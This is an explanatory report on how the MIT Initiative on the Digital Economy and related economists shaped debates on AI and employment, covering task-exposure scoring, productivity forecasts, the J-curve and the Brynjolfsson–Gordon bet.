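# How the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy influenced debates about AI and jobs

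## What is the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, and how did its ideas reach policymakers?

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) is a research center at MIT's business school, the Sloan School of Management. Its researchers study how digital technology changes companies, markets and work. Most people outside business schools know it through its founders, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the research scientist Andrew McAfee, whose books in the early 2010s drew wide public attention to the question of how intelligent machines would affect jobs.

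Four ideas about AI and work spread largely through Brynjolfsson, McAfee and their collaborators: that computers have opened a "second machine age", that one can judge what AI will do to a job by scoring its tasks, that new technology raises measured productivity only after a delay, and that tools for assisting workers are better than tools for replacing them. These ideas belong only loosely to the Initiative, because the first of the books came out before it existed, and Brynjolfsson has worked at Stanford University since 2020.

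### The people and the dates

The Initiative grew out of the MIT Center for Digital Business, where Brynjolfsson was director and McAfee was principal research scientist. In February 2013 the technologist and blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2013) wrote that MIT had just launched the Initiative, which he described as university-wide. The July launch notice, *New MIT Sloan Initiative Targets the Digital Economy* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2013), presented it as a business school project with four research areas: the future of work, big data, business models and networks. The *2020 MIT IDE Annual Report* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2021) puts the founding in 2014, but 2013 is the better date because both accounts from the time support it.

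In March 2020 MIT Sloan (2020) announced that Sinan Aral would take over as director on July 1. The Initiative's best-known voice on jobs was leaving around the same time. Aral was known for research on social networks, including a widely cited study of how true and false news spread online, and the school's plans for his term reflected that. The Initiative's agenda was becoming broader, with AI and the future of work remaining alongside social media, online experiments, market design and platforms.

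Brynjolfsson went to Stanford that July to lead the new Stanford Digital Economy Lab, as Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, had announced in *Erik Brynjolfsson to join Stanford faculty*. Christie Ko, previously the Initiative's associate director, joined him in leading the lab, according to The Stanford Daily's *Digital Economy Lab to join Stanford HAI Institute* (2020). McAfee stayed at MIT. In August 2026, the Initiative's *Research Group Leaders* page still listed Aral as director and McAfee as co-director among its nine research group leaders. David Verrill, the long-serving executive director, retired in 2026, and Colleen Berger, a former IBM executive who had also run executive education at MIT Sloan, now holds the post, according to the Initiative's *Colleen Berger* page.

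Two other MIT economists, David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, appear throughout this debate, often as critics. They belong to MIT's Department of Economics, which is separate from the Initiative and which Autor has headed since July 1, 2026 (Daniel, 2026, *David Autor named head of the Department of Economics*). MIT has no single view of AI and jobs, and some of the sharpest disagreements in the field are between colleagues there.

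### What the two books argued

In 2011, Brynjolfsson and McAfee self-published *Race Against the Machine*, a short e-book about why hiring in the United States had barely recovered after two years of economic growth. They proposed that technology was moving too fast for workers' skills and companies' ways of organizing themselves to keep up. Some economists instead blamed weak demand after the financial crisis, and others held nearly the opposite view, that innovation had slowed.

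Brynjolfsson and McAfee used an old story about a chessboard to explain why machines that had disappointed for decades might suddenly start driving cars. An inventor asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The quantities stay manageable for the first 32 squares and become absurd after that. Brynjolfsson and McAfee started from 1958, when the US government began to track business investment in information technology, and assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings take 48 years, which puts the start of the second half of the board in 2006. That date depends on both the starting year and the doubling rate, and the calculation concerns computing power, not what businesses do with it. The story was easy to remember and spread easily.

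*The Second Machine Age* (2014), a bestseller, is the longer and more careful book. Its central comparison is with the Industrial Revolution. It argues that computers multiply mental power the way steam engines multiplied muscle power. Steam engines and computers, like electricity, are standard examples of what economists call general purpose technologies, which are used across most industries and prompt further inventions. The book attributes the unusual power of digital technology to three features: it improves exponentially, anything in digital form costs almost nothing to copy, and existing inventions can be combined into new ones without being used up.

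The book then divides the economic consequences into "bounty" and "spread." Bounty is the growth in total wealth, including benefits such as free online services that gross domestic product mostly doesn't count. Spread is the widening gap between those who gain a lot and those who gain little or lose. The book gives three causes of spread. New technology raises the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, shifts income from workers to owners of capital, and creates "superstar" markets, in which the best or luckiest product can serve everyone at once and the runner-up earns very little.

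They advised people to race with the machines instead of against them. In the terms that later became standard, they preferred augmentation to automation. Automation means using a machine to do a task that a person did before, while augmentation means using a machine to help a person do a task better or do something new. A favorite example came from chess, where two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a 2005 tournament against grandmasters who also had machines to help them. The amateurs were better at working with the software. The example is less persuasive now because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little. The debate about augmentation is largely about whether the same will happen in other kinds of work.

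The book's near-term policy recommendations were conventional: better schools, more start-ups, more research money, infrastructure and skilled immigration. For the longer term, the book favored a bolder policy, a negative income tax, under which the government tops up the earnings of people below a certain income.

### The great decoupling

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's evidence for "spread" was a pattern they called the great decoupling. They followed four measures of the American economy: output per person, labor productivity (output per hour worked), private employment, and the income of the median household, the one in the middle of the income distribution. For about three decades after the Second World War, all four rose together. In the 1980s, median income began to lag. Around 2000, employment growth also weakened, while productivity kept rising.

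An economy can grow more productive for a generation without raising the median household's income, because average income can rise while the median doesn't. If five households earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, the average and the median are both $60,000. If the richest household then earns another $100,000, the average rises by a third, to $80,000, but the median stays at $60,000.

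It is fairly well established that the lines separated, although the size of the gap depends on adjustments for prices, household size and benefits such as health insurance. Why they separated is much harder to establish. Over the same years, trade with China grew, unions weakened, tax policy changed and the population aged. Brynjolfsson and McAfee knew this, and they signed a 2015 open letter acknowledging that outsourcing and offshoring contributed, but adding that recent globalization itself relied on information technology. That point is reasonable, but it makes the technological explanation hard to test, because evidence for the main rival explanation, globalization, now partly supports it too.

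### An appeal to the public

The letter was the most direct attempt by the Initiative's founders to turn the ideas in the books into a program. MIT Technology Review published it in June 2015 as the *Open Letter on the Digital Economy*, with sixteen signatures. Besides Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the signatories included the Nobel laureate Michael Spence; Laura Tyson, who had chaired President Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers; the investor Vinod Khosla; Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce; and Mustafa Suleyman of Google DeepMind. They said that whether robots will take our jobs is the wrong question because it treats people as powerless to shape how technology affects work.

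The signatories asked government to make basic changes in education, infrastructure, entrepreneurship, trade, immigration and research, and to begin a conversation about taxes, transfers and public investment. They asked business leaders to develop forms of organization that create broad opportunity as well as profit. They also called for more and better research, admitting that they did not have all the answers.

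*Digital Economy Open Letter* (2016), an entry in the Future of Life Institute's collection of open letters on technology, somewhat inaccurately describes the letter as the work of a team of economists with specific policy suggestions. About a third of the signatories were academic economists, and most of the rest were technology executives and investors. Nobody signed for a trade union. The policy section names areas but proposes no bill, budget or tax rate that an official could have adopted. The institute works on the risks of advanced AI, and Brynjolfsson also gave the overview talk on AI and economics at its first AI conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

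### Cited, consulted, obeyed

There is good evidence that government officials cited Brynjolfsson and McAfee, and even better evidence that they asked the two researchers for advice. There is little evidence that officials decided anything differently because of what the two said. These degrees of influence are easy to confuse. Citing a researcher commits officials to nothing, while asking for advice means that they take the researcher seriously.

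In December 2016 the Obama White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. Much like the 2014 book, it argued that AI would make the country richer but that the gains might go to a few, so government should invest in the technology, train people for it and help those who lose out. But its central job-loss estimates came from other sources. The higher one, that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk, came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, and the lower one, 9 percent, came from researchers writing for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The White House economists could also draw on decades of research on technology and inequality done independently of the Initiative. The similarity between the report and the book is therefore weak evidence that the book influenced the report.

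The 2019 *Economic Report of the President*, written by Donald Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, is a clearer example of citation. The council quoted *The Second Machine Age* on the power of the new technology and, in the same discussion, called a narrow focus on job losses misleading. It used the book to describe the technology rather than to support a policy. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who wrote the book, had said something similar about jobs in the 2015 letter, so the council's remark was not a rebuke to them. But unlike people with a more relaxed view, they thought a good outcome would take deliberate effort.

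Requests for advice are a better measure of standing. Brynjolfsson testified before Congress on AI and the future of work in September 2019. More substantially, he and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, twice led committees of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on scientific questions. The first committee reported in 2017, while Brynjolfsson was still at MIT. Its members could not say how fast automation would proceed, and much of their advice was to find out through a sustained research program and better data. In a *Nature* article that year, Mitchell and Brynjolfsson warned that without such data, policymakers would be flying blind.

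Congress requested the second study in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the committee published it in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. Brynjolfsson was at Stanford by then, so his earlier career is part of the Initiative's history, but this report is not. Autor also sat on the committee, which makes the report harder to dismiss as one school's opinion. The report recommended, among other things, tracking AI's effects on work in close to real time. Official labor statistics are poorly suited to this because they count people by occupation, so a paralegal whose software now drafts half the documents is still counted as a paralegal.

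### From a recommendation to a data hub

The closest thing to such a decision came in July 2025, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. According to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026), the plan calls for recurring analyses and scenarios covering a range of possible AI impacts, and the department will work with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said in April 2026 that the hub would open in "the coming months" and would include company data never before shared with the government.

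By July the U.S. Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page listed 41 founding partners, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Indeed and Walmart, but still described the hub in the future tense. The list includes no labor union, although Stockton had told FedScoop that unions should be at the table. Several partners sell AI, and some sell it to replace or speed up the work that the hub is meant to monitor. Their data may well be the best available, but the department has not explained on the page how outside researchers will be able to check it.

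All this closely resembles what the two committees had recommended, but the resemblance doesn't show that they caused it. FedScoop and the U.S. Department of Labor both trace the hub to the president's plan, and neither mentions Brynjolfsson, Mitchell or the National Academies. Many other people also wanted better data. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper on the hub from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, begins with the disagreement among experts. Some economists expect modest effects on employment in the near term, while other economists and several AI developers warn of large effects within one to five years. An official could see that range and conclude that the government needed data without ever having read a National Academies report. Probably the committees helped make the idea respectable and others put it into practice.

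Congress has moved more slowly. In December 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which some Democrats support. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the bill would require the Labor Department to set up the hub, add questions about AI to federal surveys, track workers as they move between affected jobs, and develop benchmarks for which tasks machines may take over. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

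At a Senate hearing on July 29, 2026, the witnesses wanted to go further. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, proposed linking companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and pay. She also proposed adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file, which would let economists see which jobs are growing or shrinking. She told the senators that early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI, and that the weak job market for young workers seemed to come more from slower hiring than from layoffs. Ken Clark, who runs the Indianapolis workforce group EmployIndy, worried less about unemployment than about the loss of the entry-level jobs that start careers. At the time of the hearing, the PREPARE Act was still a bill, and the hub depended on a presidential plan that a later administration could drop.

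## Can scoring jobs task by task show what AI will do to them?

To score a job, economists break it into tasks, judge how well AI could do each one, and average the results. Much of the method's appeal is that they can do this long before any effect shows up in employment statistics. The scores are a reasonable guide to where AI could be useful. People often use them to predict which jobs will disappear or whose pay will fall, but the scores predict those outcomes poorly.

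The idea of a job as a bundle of tasks is older than the Initiative. Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set it out in 2003 to explain how computers were changing work. In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) credited that earlier work and applied the idea to machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve through experience. Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock were both at MIT Sloan at the time, and the Initiative provided funding for the research.

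### How the scoring works

The scoring uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do. The version that Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock used covered 964 occupations and 18,156 tasks, or about 19 tasks per occupation. The database also links the tasks to 2,069 broader work activities that different occupations share.

Paid raters on a crowdsourcing website scored each activity against 23 statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." One criterion was whether the actions and results are measurable enough for a machine to learn the link between them. A task scored lower if it required heavy physical activity. The researchers averaged the ratings for each task, and then for each occupation.

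"What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?" found that most occupations included some tasks suitable for machine learning, but few if any consisted only of such tasks. It concluded that companies would mostly redesign jobs, giving some tasks to machines and regrouping the rest, and that automation of whole jobs would matter less.

That conclusion has held up better than the ranking of occupations. Each occupation's score was an average, so a job with one task at 4.5 and one at 2.5 got the same score as a job with two tasks at 3.5. Averaging also pushed nearly all occupations together, with the middle half scoring between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78, and concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9, just ahead of undertakers. Differences this small can't support a confident list of threatened jobs, and Brynjolfsson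 and colleagues didn't offer one. They warned that the scores reflected only technical feasibility, not cost, law or custom, and that the rubric would need updating as the technology improved.

### Rescoring jobs for language models

Five years later, Rock, by then at the University of Pennsylvania, worked with three researchers at OpenAI to update the rubric for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) replaced the 23 statements with essentially a single test of whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task, with no loss of quality. The title is a pun on the models' name and "general purpose technologies."

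Each task went into one of three categories:

- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the model alone can halve the time.
- **E2, exposure with extra software:** the model can halve the time only if someone builds additional tools around it.

Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, both sorted the tasks. They put about 15 percent of tasks in E1. With E2 included, the share rose to 47 percent according to the human raters and 56 percent according to GPT-4. The two most quoted results are that around 80 percent of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed.

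The 19 percent depends heavily on Eloundou and colleagues' decision to count each E2 task as half exposed. If they had ignored E2 tasks, only 3 percent of workers would have had more than half their tasks exposed, by the human ratings. If they had counted those tasks in full, the figure would have been as high as 49 percent. The 19 percent is best read as a midpoint between nobody building the extra software and companies building all of it.

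The ratings are also less reliable than they look. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 81 percent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. But each marked only about 15 percent of tasks as exposed, and two raters who picked that many at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. They agreed more closely on whole occupations. The human raters knew language models well but mostly didn't know the occupations they were judging, a weakness that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged.

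They also defined exposure to include workers whether AI helps them or replaces them. A paralegal who uses AI to draft contracts twice as fast is exposed, and so is one whose employer no longer needs paralegals.

Headlines often miss this distinction. In late 2025 news reports credited MIT with finding that AI could already replace 11.7 percent of the American workforce. The figure comes from *The Iceberg Index* (2025), by a group based around the MIT Media Lab and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center. The Initiative did not produce it. The index measures the wage value of skills that AI can technically perform, so the 11.7 percent is a share of wages, not of workers. It sets a low threshold, counting a skill as automatable if tools exist that a language model can use for the relevant tasks, and it doesn't forecast layoffs.

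### From exposure scores to a growth forecast

Economists have also used exposure scores to forecast growth. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* combined estimates of exposure with measured gains from AI and likely rates of adoption. It forecast that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor, capital and other inputs combined. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that analyzes US policy, also used the scores by Eloundou and colleagues. It applied a formula from Acemoglu, whose own forecast is much lower than the OECD's.

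Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, started from a result known as Hulten's theorem. Applied to AI, it implies that the productivity gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy that AI affects, multiplied by the average saving there. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* is an online tool that lists his inputs, and the arithmetic is short:

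1. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20 percent of the economy.
2. Within ten years, companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks. That leaves 4.6 percent of the economy.
3. AI saves 27 percent of labor costs on these tasks. Labor accounts for only 53.5 percent of the value produced, so the overall saving is about 14.4 percent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

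Short accounts of the formula often leave out the labor share. Without it, the gain would nearly double, to 1.2 percent.

Acemoglu is among the best-known skeptics about AI and growth, yet much of his evidence comes from people with past or present ties to the Initiative. Rock helped create the exposure scores. The 27 percent is an average from two experiments, including a study of customer service workers that Brynjolfsson co-wrote after moving to Stanford. The 23 percent comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Neil Thompson, who runs a research group at the Initiative as well as MIT's FutureTech project. Its co-author Wensu Li was a postdoctoral researcher at the Initiative, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*.

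Thompson's team studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and compared the cost of each system with the wages it would save. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) gives the example of a small bakery where bakers check ingredients by eye. A camera system could probably spot spoiled food, but inspection takes only part of a few people's day, so the bakery would save little in wages by buying one. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that automating 80 percent of vision tasks was technically feasible, but only 23 percent, measured by pay, were also worth automating.

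All vision tasks together account for less than 2 percent of US pay outside farming, so the 23 percent figure applies to only a small part of the economy. Acemoglu applied it to AI in general because there was little better evidence. In its own publicity, the Initiative stretched the figure to cover jobs, although the study had not estimated job losses. The summary line of its *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024) was that AI would displace only a quarter of potential tasks "and jobs" in the near term.

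### The same formula, ten times the growth

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) puts different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and gets a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, which is about ten times his, and no single input explains the difference.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Reason for the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the economy | 20% | 60% | A study that rated workers' abilities instead of tasks |
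| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | Computing costs fall 22% a year |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | An experiment with programmers is included |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | They cite 57% as Acemoglu's value |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The 60 percent is the weakest of the higher inputs because it is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the share of GDP would be similar. They have the better argument on profitability. Svanberg, Li and colleagues calculated the 23 percent at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI gets no cheaper for a decade. The same study projected that if costs fell by about a fifth each year, roughly half of the tasks would be worth automating after ten years, and if costs halved each year, about 80 percent would be.

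AI progress since 2024 has made Acemoglu's other two AI inputs look low as well. The exposure scores date from early 2023, and today's models do much of what the raters then assumed would need extra software. The 27 percent comes from experiments with early chatbots and assistants. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, a saving of at least 75 percent. Among staff at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the survey, 59 percent reported savings that large. The survey doesn't give a new average, because it asked about tasks that suit AI and people are often poor judges of their own speed.

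Anthropic's economists have also published newer inputs for three possible paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI is used for 4 percent of tasks in the "modest" scenario, 12 percent in the "substantial" one and nearly a third in the "extreme" one. The MIT Stone Center puts the corresponding TFP gains at 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent over six years. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, only faster, so economists at a company that sells AI still consider something like his number possible, though only as the low case.

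Higher inputs may overstate AI's effect, because they mostly describe what AI could do, and companies may be slow to use it. But all of these estimates could still be too low, because the formula covers AI that makes existing goods and services cheaper and leaves out AI that speeds up research, which Aghion and Bunel thought could raise growth permanently.

### Testing AI on the tasks themselves

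In all the exposure studies so far, someone judged what AI could probably do. Thompson's group has since taken a more direct approach by giving the tasks to AI models and having people with experience of the job grade the results. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with the Labor Department's task list and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. They wrote two realistic examples of each task and gave each example to five models from a pool of more than 40. The graders rated the answers from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning that a manager would accept the work without edits as minimally sufficient.

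The first version, from March 2026, had about 17,000 ratings of some 3,000 tasks. A July revision has more than 60,000 ratings of 6,648 tasks. In the revision, success rates ranged from about 50 percent for legal tasks to 69 percent for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

The title refers to two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing at a certain kind of task to nearly always succeeding, and the workers who do it get little warning. In a rising tide, AI improves gradually at almost everything. Earlier tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looked more like a wave, with success falling steeply as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues found a much gentler decline. From a starting point of 60 percent, the success rate was only about seven percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long.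 The difference may come from the kind of work, since METR mostly used software and research problems with definite answers, while the MIT team used ordinary office tasks with many acceptable answers.

In March the team projected that by 2029 models would produce minimally sufficient work on most of the studied text tasks 80 to 95 percent of the time. The July version changed the date to 2030 and the range to 88–97 percent. Both projections assume AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Mertens and colleagues regard that as a fast scenario, because they doubt computing power can keep growing as quickly as it has.

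At a 90 percent success rate, one answer in ten would still fall short of "minimally sufficient," and someone would have to find and fix it. The team expected near-perfect results to take several more years. They also gave the models all the information they needed in a single prompt, whereas an office worker often has to find it in old files or get it from a colleague. Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* that at the Initiative's 2026 conference, Thompson called fitting AI into a real workplace a "last mile problem" and stressed that losing tasks is different from losing jobs.

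Some features of the test probably make AI look less capable than it is. The models had to answer in no more than 700 words, couldn't open files or use other software, and date from 2025 or earlier. It is hard to say whether the projection is too high or too low overall, but graded work is clearly better evidence of capability than a rater's guess.

### Which tasks go matters more than how many

Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would not be enough to predict what happens to pay. Autor and Thompson (2025) illustrate this in *Expertise* with accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work that software took over, so they would have had similar exposure scores, but their pay then moved in opposite directions.

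Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks (including bookkeepers) in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained in each job. Software took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining work required more judgment and problem-solving, so fewer people were qualified to do it, and those who were could earn more. For inventory clerks, software took over the harder tasks, such as computing prices and checking records. The remaining work was largely counting, stocking and weighing, which many more people could do, and the extra competition held down pay.

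Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, comparing official job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. They measured expertise by the vocabulary of each task description, treating rare, specialized words as a sign of specialized work. Losing easy tasks was generally associated with higher pay and fewer jobs, while losing expert tasks was associated with lower pay and more jobs. Separately, occupations that gained tasks overall tended to grow. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

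In their lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, Autor and Thompson (2024) complained that economists as well as journalists equate exposure with job loss. That is a fair criticism of many forecasts, but less so of Eloundou and colleagues, who had explicitly left open whether exposure leads to job loss. In a later essay on AI, *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the same technology can make some elite occupations harder to enter and open others to more people.

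Applying this theory to AI requires knowing which tasks AI will take over first, and the rising-tide results make that harder to predict. If models improve at expert and simple tasks together, it isn't obvious whether the work left in a job will be more skilled or less. The theory also assumes that people still have to do the remaining tasks, so it is much less informative about jobs in which AI can eventually do nearly every task.

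## Why might AI take years to raise productivity, and was Robert Gordon right to doubt it?

AI that can do a large share of office work should eventually raise labor productivity. In the 2010s AI improved quickly, yet productivity growth stayed low. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) tried to explain how both could be true. They presented the work at a conference in September 2017, when Brynjolfsson directed the Initiative and Rock was a doctoral student at MIT Sloan. Chad Syverson is an economist at the University of Chicago. The Initiative partly funded the work.

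Between 2010 and 2016, the error rate of image-recognition software on a standard test fell from over 30 percent to under 5 percent, about the same as a person's. Yet from 2005 to 2016 US labor productivity grew by only 1.3 percent a year, compared with 2.8 percent from 1995 to 2004. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the OECD had figures. Something similar had happened with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

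### Four explanations for the missing growth

Perhaps people had false hopes for AI. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and passenger jets no longer fly faster than sound. AI had disappointed people before, too. In 1967 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating it within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this possibility seriously but thought it was too early to give up on AI.

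Mismeasurement could also make growth look slow, but only if the share of value missing from GDP is rising. Smartphones and social networks give people a lot of value that barely appears in GDP, but the statistics also missed much of the value of radio, television and antibiotics. To explain the slowdown, the missing share would have to be rising by a lot. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), in *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, calculated that US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing as it did from 1995 to 2004. Free online services could account for only part of that gap.

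A few companies might be capturing the gains at the expense of others. Two of the most profitable uses of AI in 2017 were targeting online ads and automated trading, where one company's gain is often another's loss. The gap between leading companies and the rest was growing, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubted that companies wasted enough in competing for profits to cancel out the benefits.

They favored delay as the explanation. In their view, the technology works, but companies need years to learn how to use it and reorganize around it. Optimism about the future can then be justified even though past productivity data are disappointing.

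A delay in AI's effects can explain why AI had not yet raised productivity growth, but not why growth fell. The slowdown began around 2005, and as late as 2012 investors put only $589 million into AI companies worldwide. Companies reorganizing themselves around AI therefore did not cause the slowdown in those years.

### How the J-curve works

The standard precedent is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David compared with the computer in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shaft. Rearranging them required new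 buildings and new ways of managing. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and about half by 1920, but manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

A company that adopts AI also has to train people, redesign processes and reorganize departments. Economists call this intangible investment because it creates something of lasting value that isn't physical. National statistics mostly don't count it as investment. When a company pays employees to redesign the organization, their wages count as a cost, but the new organization doesn't count as output the way an office building would if they had built one.

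A company with 100 hours of labor a year illustrates the effect on the figures. In year two, it moves 10 of those hours from production to retraining worth 10 units of output. In year three, everyone returns to production, and the retraining pays off.

| | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hours spent on retraining | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 108 |
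| Value of the retraining | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 108 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in year two, although the company has produced as much value as before. In year three, measured productivity rises from 90 to 108, a gain of 20 percent, while the true gain is 8 percent. On a chart, the measured line dips and then climbs steeply, a bit like the letter J. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, suggested the comparison.

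TFP has a further problem. It is supposed to count all inputs, not just labor, but the statistics leave out the workers' new skills, which by year three are a form of capital, just as a new machine would be. Measured TFP is therefore 8 percent higher than in year one, but if all 8 extra units come from the skills, true TFP hasn't risen.

In the same example, if the company spent 10 hours on retraining every year, its measured output would always be too low, but its measured growth rate would be about right. The statistics understate growth only while uncounted investment is rising faster than output.

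Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the size of the effect for computer hardware and software in *The Productivity J-Curve*, which they circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021, after Brynjolfsson and Rock had left MIT. They found that by the end of 2017 the true level of US TFP was 15.9 percent higher than the official one. Since they couldn't observe the intangible assets directly, they inferred them from share prices. Investors value companies with a lot of computer capital at far more than the equipment cost, and they attributed the difference to the training and reorganization that accompanied the equipment. Share prices are also high when companies face little competition or investors are too optimistic, so the true gap in TFP could be much smaller.

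### Gordon's case against a new boom

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, is the best known of those who argue that the optimists expected too much. He made the case in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) and a long history, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

Gordon argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing, transformed life in a way that can happen only once. Plumbing freed households from carrying water. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, and then stopped getting faster. In the 2012 paper he asked readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002, including smartphones, or give up running water and indoor toilets, and he expected most to give up the newer inventions.

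In Gordon's account, computers raised productivity mostly between about 1995 and 2004, when offices replaced paper with networked computers and the internet. After that, he argued, new devices did more for entertainment and communication than for output at work. He expected AI to be one more gradual improvement.

Gordon also described several "headwinds" that would hold growth back even if innovation continued at its recent pace. The population is aging, so fewer people work. Americans' level of education no longer rises as it did for most of the twentieth century. Inequality keeps much of the growth from reaching most households, and government debt will eventually mean higher taxes or lower benefits. In 2014 he forecast that over the following decades labor productivity in the whole economy would grow by 1.3 percent a year, and after-tax income per person among the bottom 99 percent would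 grow by only 0.2 percent a year.

Of Gordon's four headwinds, education has the clearest connection to output per hour. Aging mainly reduces hours worked per person, not output per hour, while inequality and debt mainly affect who gets the income. So Gordon could be wrong about productivity and still be right that most Americans' incomes will grow slowly.

The claim about great inventions is harder to judge. Research on innovation supports part of it, since the number of new ideas per researcher has declined in several fields, including computer chips, crops and drugs. But AI, unlike plumbing, can help people invent other things. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that AI tools already seem to be speeding up research. Their examples include protein research and the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes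 problem, a famous mathematical problem about the motion of fluids. If that continues, Gordon's comparison with earlier office technology will look much too modest. The discoveries would still take time to become products that raise output per hour.

### The bet

Gordon and Brynjolfsson turned their disagreement into a public bet on the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in the US private nonfarm business sector averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, and Gordon wins if it doesn't. The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year forecast in 2016 was also 1.8 percent, but the office cut it to 1.5 percent in 2017.

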